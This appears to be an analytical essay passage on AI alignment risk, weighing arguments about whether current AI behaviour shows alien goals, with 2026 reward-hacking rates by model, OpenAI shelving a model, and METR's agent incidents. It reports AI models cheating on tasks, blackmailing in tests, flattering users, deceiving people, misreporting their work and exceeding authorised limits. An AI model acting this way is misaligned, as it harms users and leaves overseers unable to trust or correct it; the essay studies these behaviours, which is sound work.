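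The two sides also disagree about what AI misbehaviour shows. The book's online supplement lists blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, among other cases, as signs of alien drives. The critics say that all of this is recognisably human. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the argument over "alien" preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. I think the commenter is right, because whether an AI's motives are strange matters less than whether they would lead it to take power.

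### Counting the good cases

Carlsmith takes the risk seriously but thinks worried people often try to "have the evidence both ways". They count an incident as a sign that AI is hard to align, but don't count the absence of incidents as a sign that it is easier.

A calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the chance of an alarming incident in a given year is 30% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy, and someone thinks hard and easy are equally likely. An incident has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise their belief that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%. A year without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78, and should lower that belief to 44%. The quiet year changes the estimate less than an incident would, but if it didn't change it at all, the person's confidence that alignment is hard could only ever go up.

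Collier makes a similar charge in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares say one reason to expect alien values is that developers grow today's AI instead of writing it by hand. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed programmers would write AI by hand. If he would reach the same conclusion either way, how companies make AI now can't be much of a reason for it.

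### Systems too weak to rebel

S.K. offers a better defence of the book. No known AI could live independently of people or take over the world, so an AI that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. If an AI with good goals and one with bad goals would both behave well today, their good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of either kind of goal. The good behaviour of the colleague with the cookies is evidence, because colleagues have been able to poison the office every day for years and have not done it.

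This defence depends on the badly motivated AI being able to tell that it would fail. An AI with worse judgement would sometimes try anyway, and people would catch it. Today's good behaviour is therefore some evidence of good motives, but it becomes weaker evidence as AIs get better at judging their own chances. Another forum commenter argued that it is unreasonable to demand experiments when there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that logical arguments count as well. Logical arguments do count, but their errors can go unnoticed until there is something to check them against.

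Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, and the ideas must work after it on the first try. In the supplement, they compare relying on the earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

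Their critics doubt that the gap is so sharp. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in a similar position while people find and fix problems. Collier points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass from the village idiot to Einstein in almost no time, and that AI has spent plenty of time in between. This is the clearest failure so far of a prediction based on his scale of intelligence, and it makes gradual progress more plausible.

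Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but somebody eventually has to trust an AI in a situation where it could successfully rebel. Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are equally honest in every test. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but not always elsewhere. He is still fairly hopeful, because an AI with schmonesty only has to avoid catastrophe in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers, for example, can label new photographs of cats reliably enough, even though they can be fooled by doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. But he shares the book's alarm at having to rely on this kind of reliability in AIs smarter than people.

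### Have the hard problems arrived?

I find Evan Hubinger's reply the most persuasive. He leads a team at Anthropic that looks for failures in the company's alignment methods, and he accepts most of the critics' evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says current models are "pretty well aligned", but he thinks researchers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, which they couldn't reliably do with a system much smarter than they are. The badly behaved models researchers have found were also easy to catch, often because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

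Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business for profit, which would directly reward gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this source at 20% to 25%, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had barely begun to train AIs that way. He has changed another estimate in response to evidence. He had given a 5% to 10% chance that simply training larger models to predict text would produce a dangerous one, and he lowered it to between 1% and 5% when this didn't happen.

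Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argued that we now have evidence about the hard part, because pessimists expected intelligent machines to be ruthless optimisers, but the ones we have resemble "multitudes of humans". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The same article reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

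Garriga-Alonso is right that a prediction failed, and people who relied on it should be less confident. But Hubinger's main worry is about a kind of training that had hardly started at the time of their exchange, so the failed prediction doesn't settle whether that worry is justified.

### Steering in 2026

Tests on more recent systems show that developers succeed unevenly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates of "reward hacking", in which an AI gets a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these rates across 25 scenarios.

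| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An optimist can point out that the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Such a large gap between companies would be surprising if training had as little influence over behaviour as the evolution analogy suggests. Differences in the models' size and purpose could explain part of the gap. But CyberScoop reported that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that they blamed training methods.

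A pessimist can reply that well-funded companies released models that cheat more than half the time. Gray Swan itself wants a rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day, and it warns that cheating on small tasks suggests larger problems on higher-stakes ones (both remarks are quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. A low rate is also not enough to tell whether a model is honest or has learned which tests to pass honestly.

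These figures at least come from outside the companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release, because of results from its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

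This is the steering disanalogy in practice. The makers of a new agent examined it, disliked what they found and kept it from the public, which no chimpanzee could have done with an early human. By December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of any model that Gray Swan tested, as one would hope if companies learn from failures. (Gray Swan measured cheating, not the faults that held back the earlier model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

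The same episode also supports the other side. OpenAI was trying to build an obedient model and got one that was less obedient than the last. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but worse at staying within users' limits, and that OpenAI did not yet know why. Hubinger would expect training for persistence to have this kind of side effect, though nobody has shown that it was the cause here. The tests worked because people could see the model's faults, and a more capable model with the same faults might have hidden them.

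### Where direct evidence exists

People no longer need animal comparisons to argue that a trained AI can act against its users' wishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an AI agent did so, and in 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and used deception. Cotra's chimpanzee may still make the point vivid, but these cases are better evidence for it. Similarly, the lower cheating rates are better evidence than golden retrievers that training can produce good behaviour.

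For claims about much more capable systems, the evidence is thinner.

| Claim | Evidence from AI itself | What the apes add |
|---|---|---|
| Training strongly influences how an AI behaves | Large differences in cheating between models | Nothing, since apes trained nobody |
| Trained AIs sometimes deceive people or exceed their instructions | METR's incidents and OpenAI's tests | Nothing |
| An AI far more capable than people could take control | Indirect: escapes and break-ins by weaker systems | Some, if human power came from something AI would share |
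| An AI would accept correction even if it could successfully resist | None | Nothing, since nobody trained humans to obey apes |
| An AI with power over people would treat them well | None | Very little, because human motives shaped how humans treated apes |

The gorilla comparison therefore still gives some support to the third claim, about power, where human control over training makes the least difference. It fails for goals, because humans steer how AI is trained, while gorillas did not steer human evolution. People who reject the comparison there still lack the evidence they most want, since no AI has yet been in a position to resist correction successfully.

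Hubinger proposes to narrow this gap with "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such an AI, they can check whether their methods detect and fix it. They could make one by training an AI for a long time to run a simulated business, then see whether it hides its goals when they try to change them. The experiment would still use an AI that people can switch off, but unlike the comparison with gorillas, it would test the mechanism behind Hubinger's main worry.
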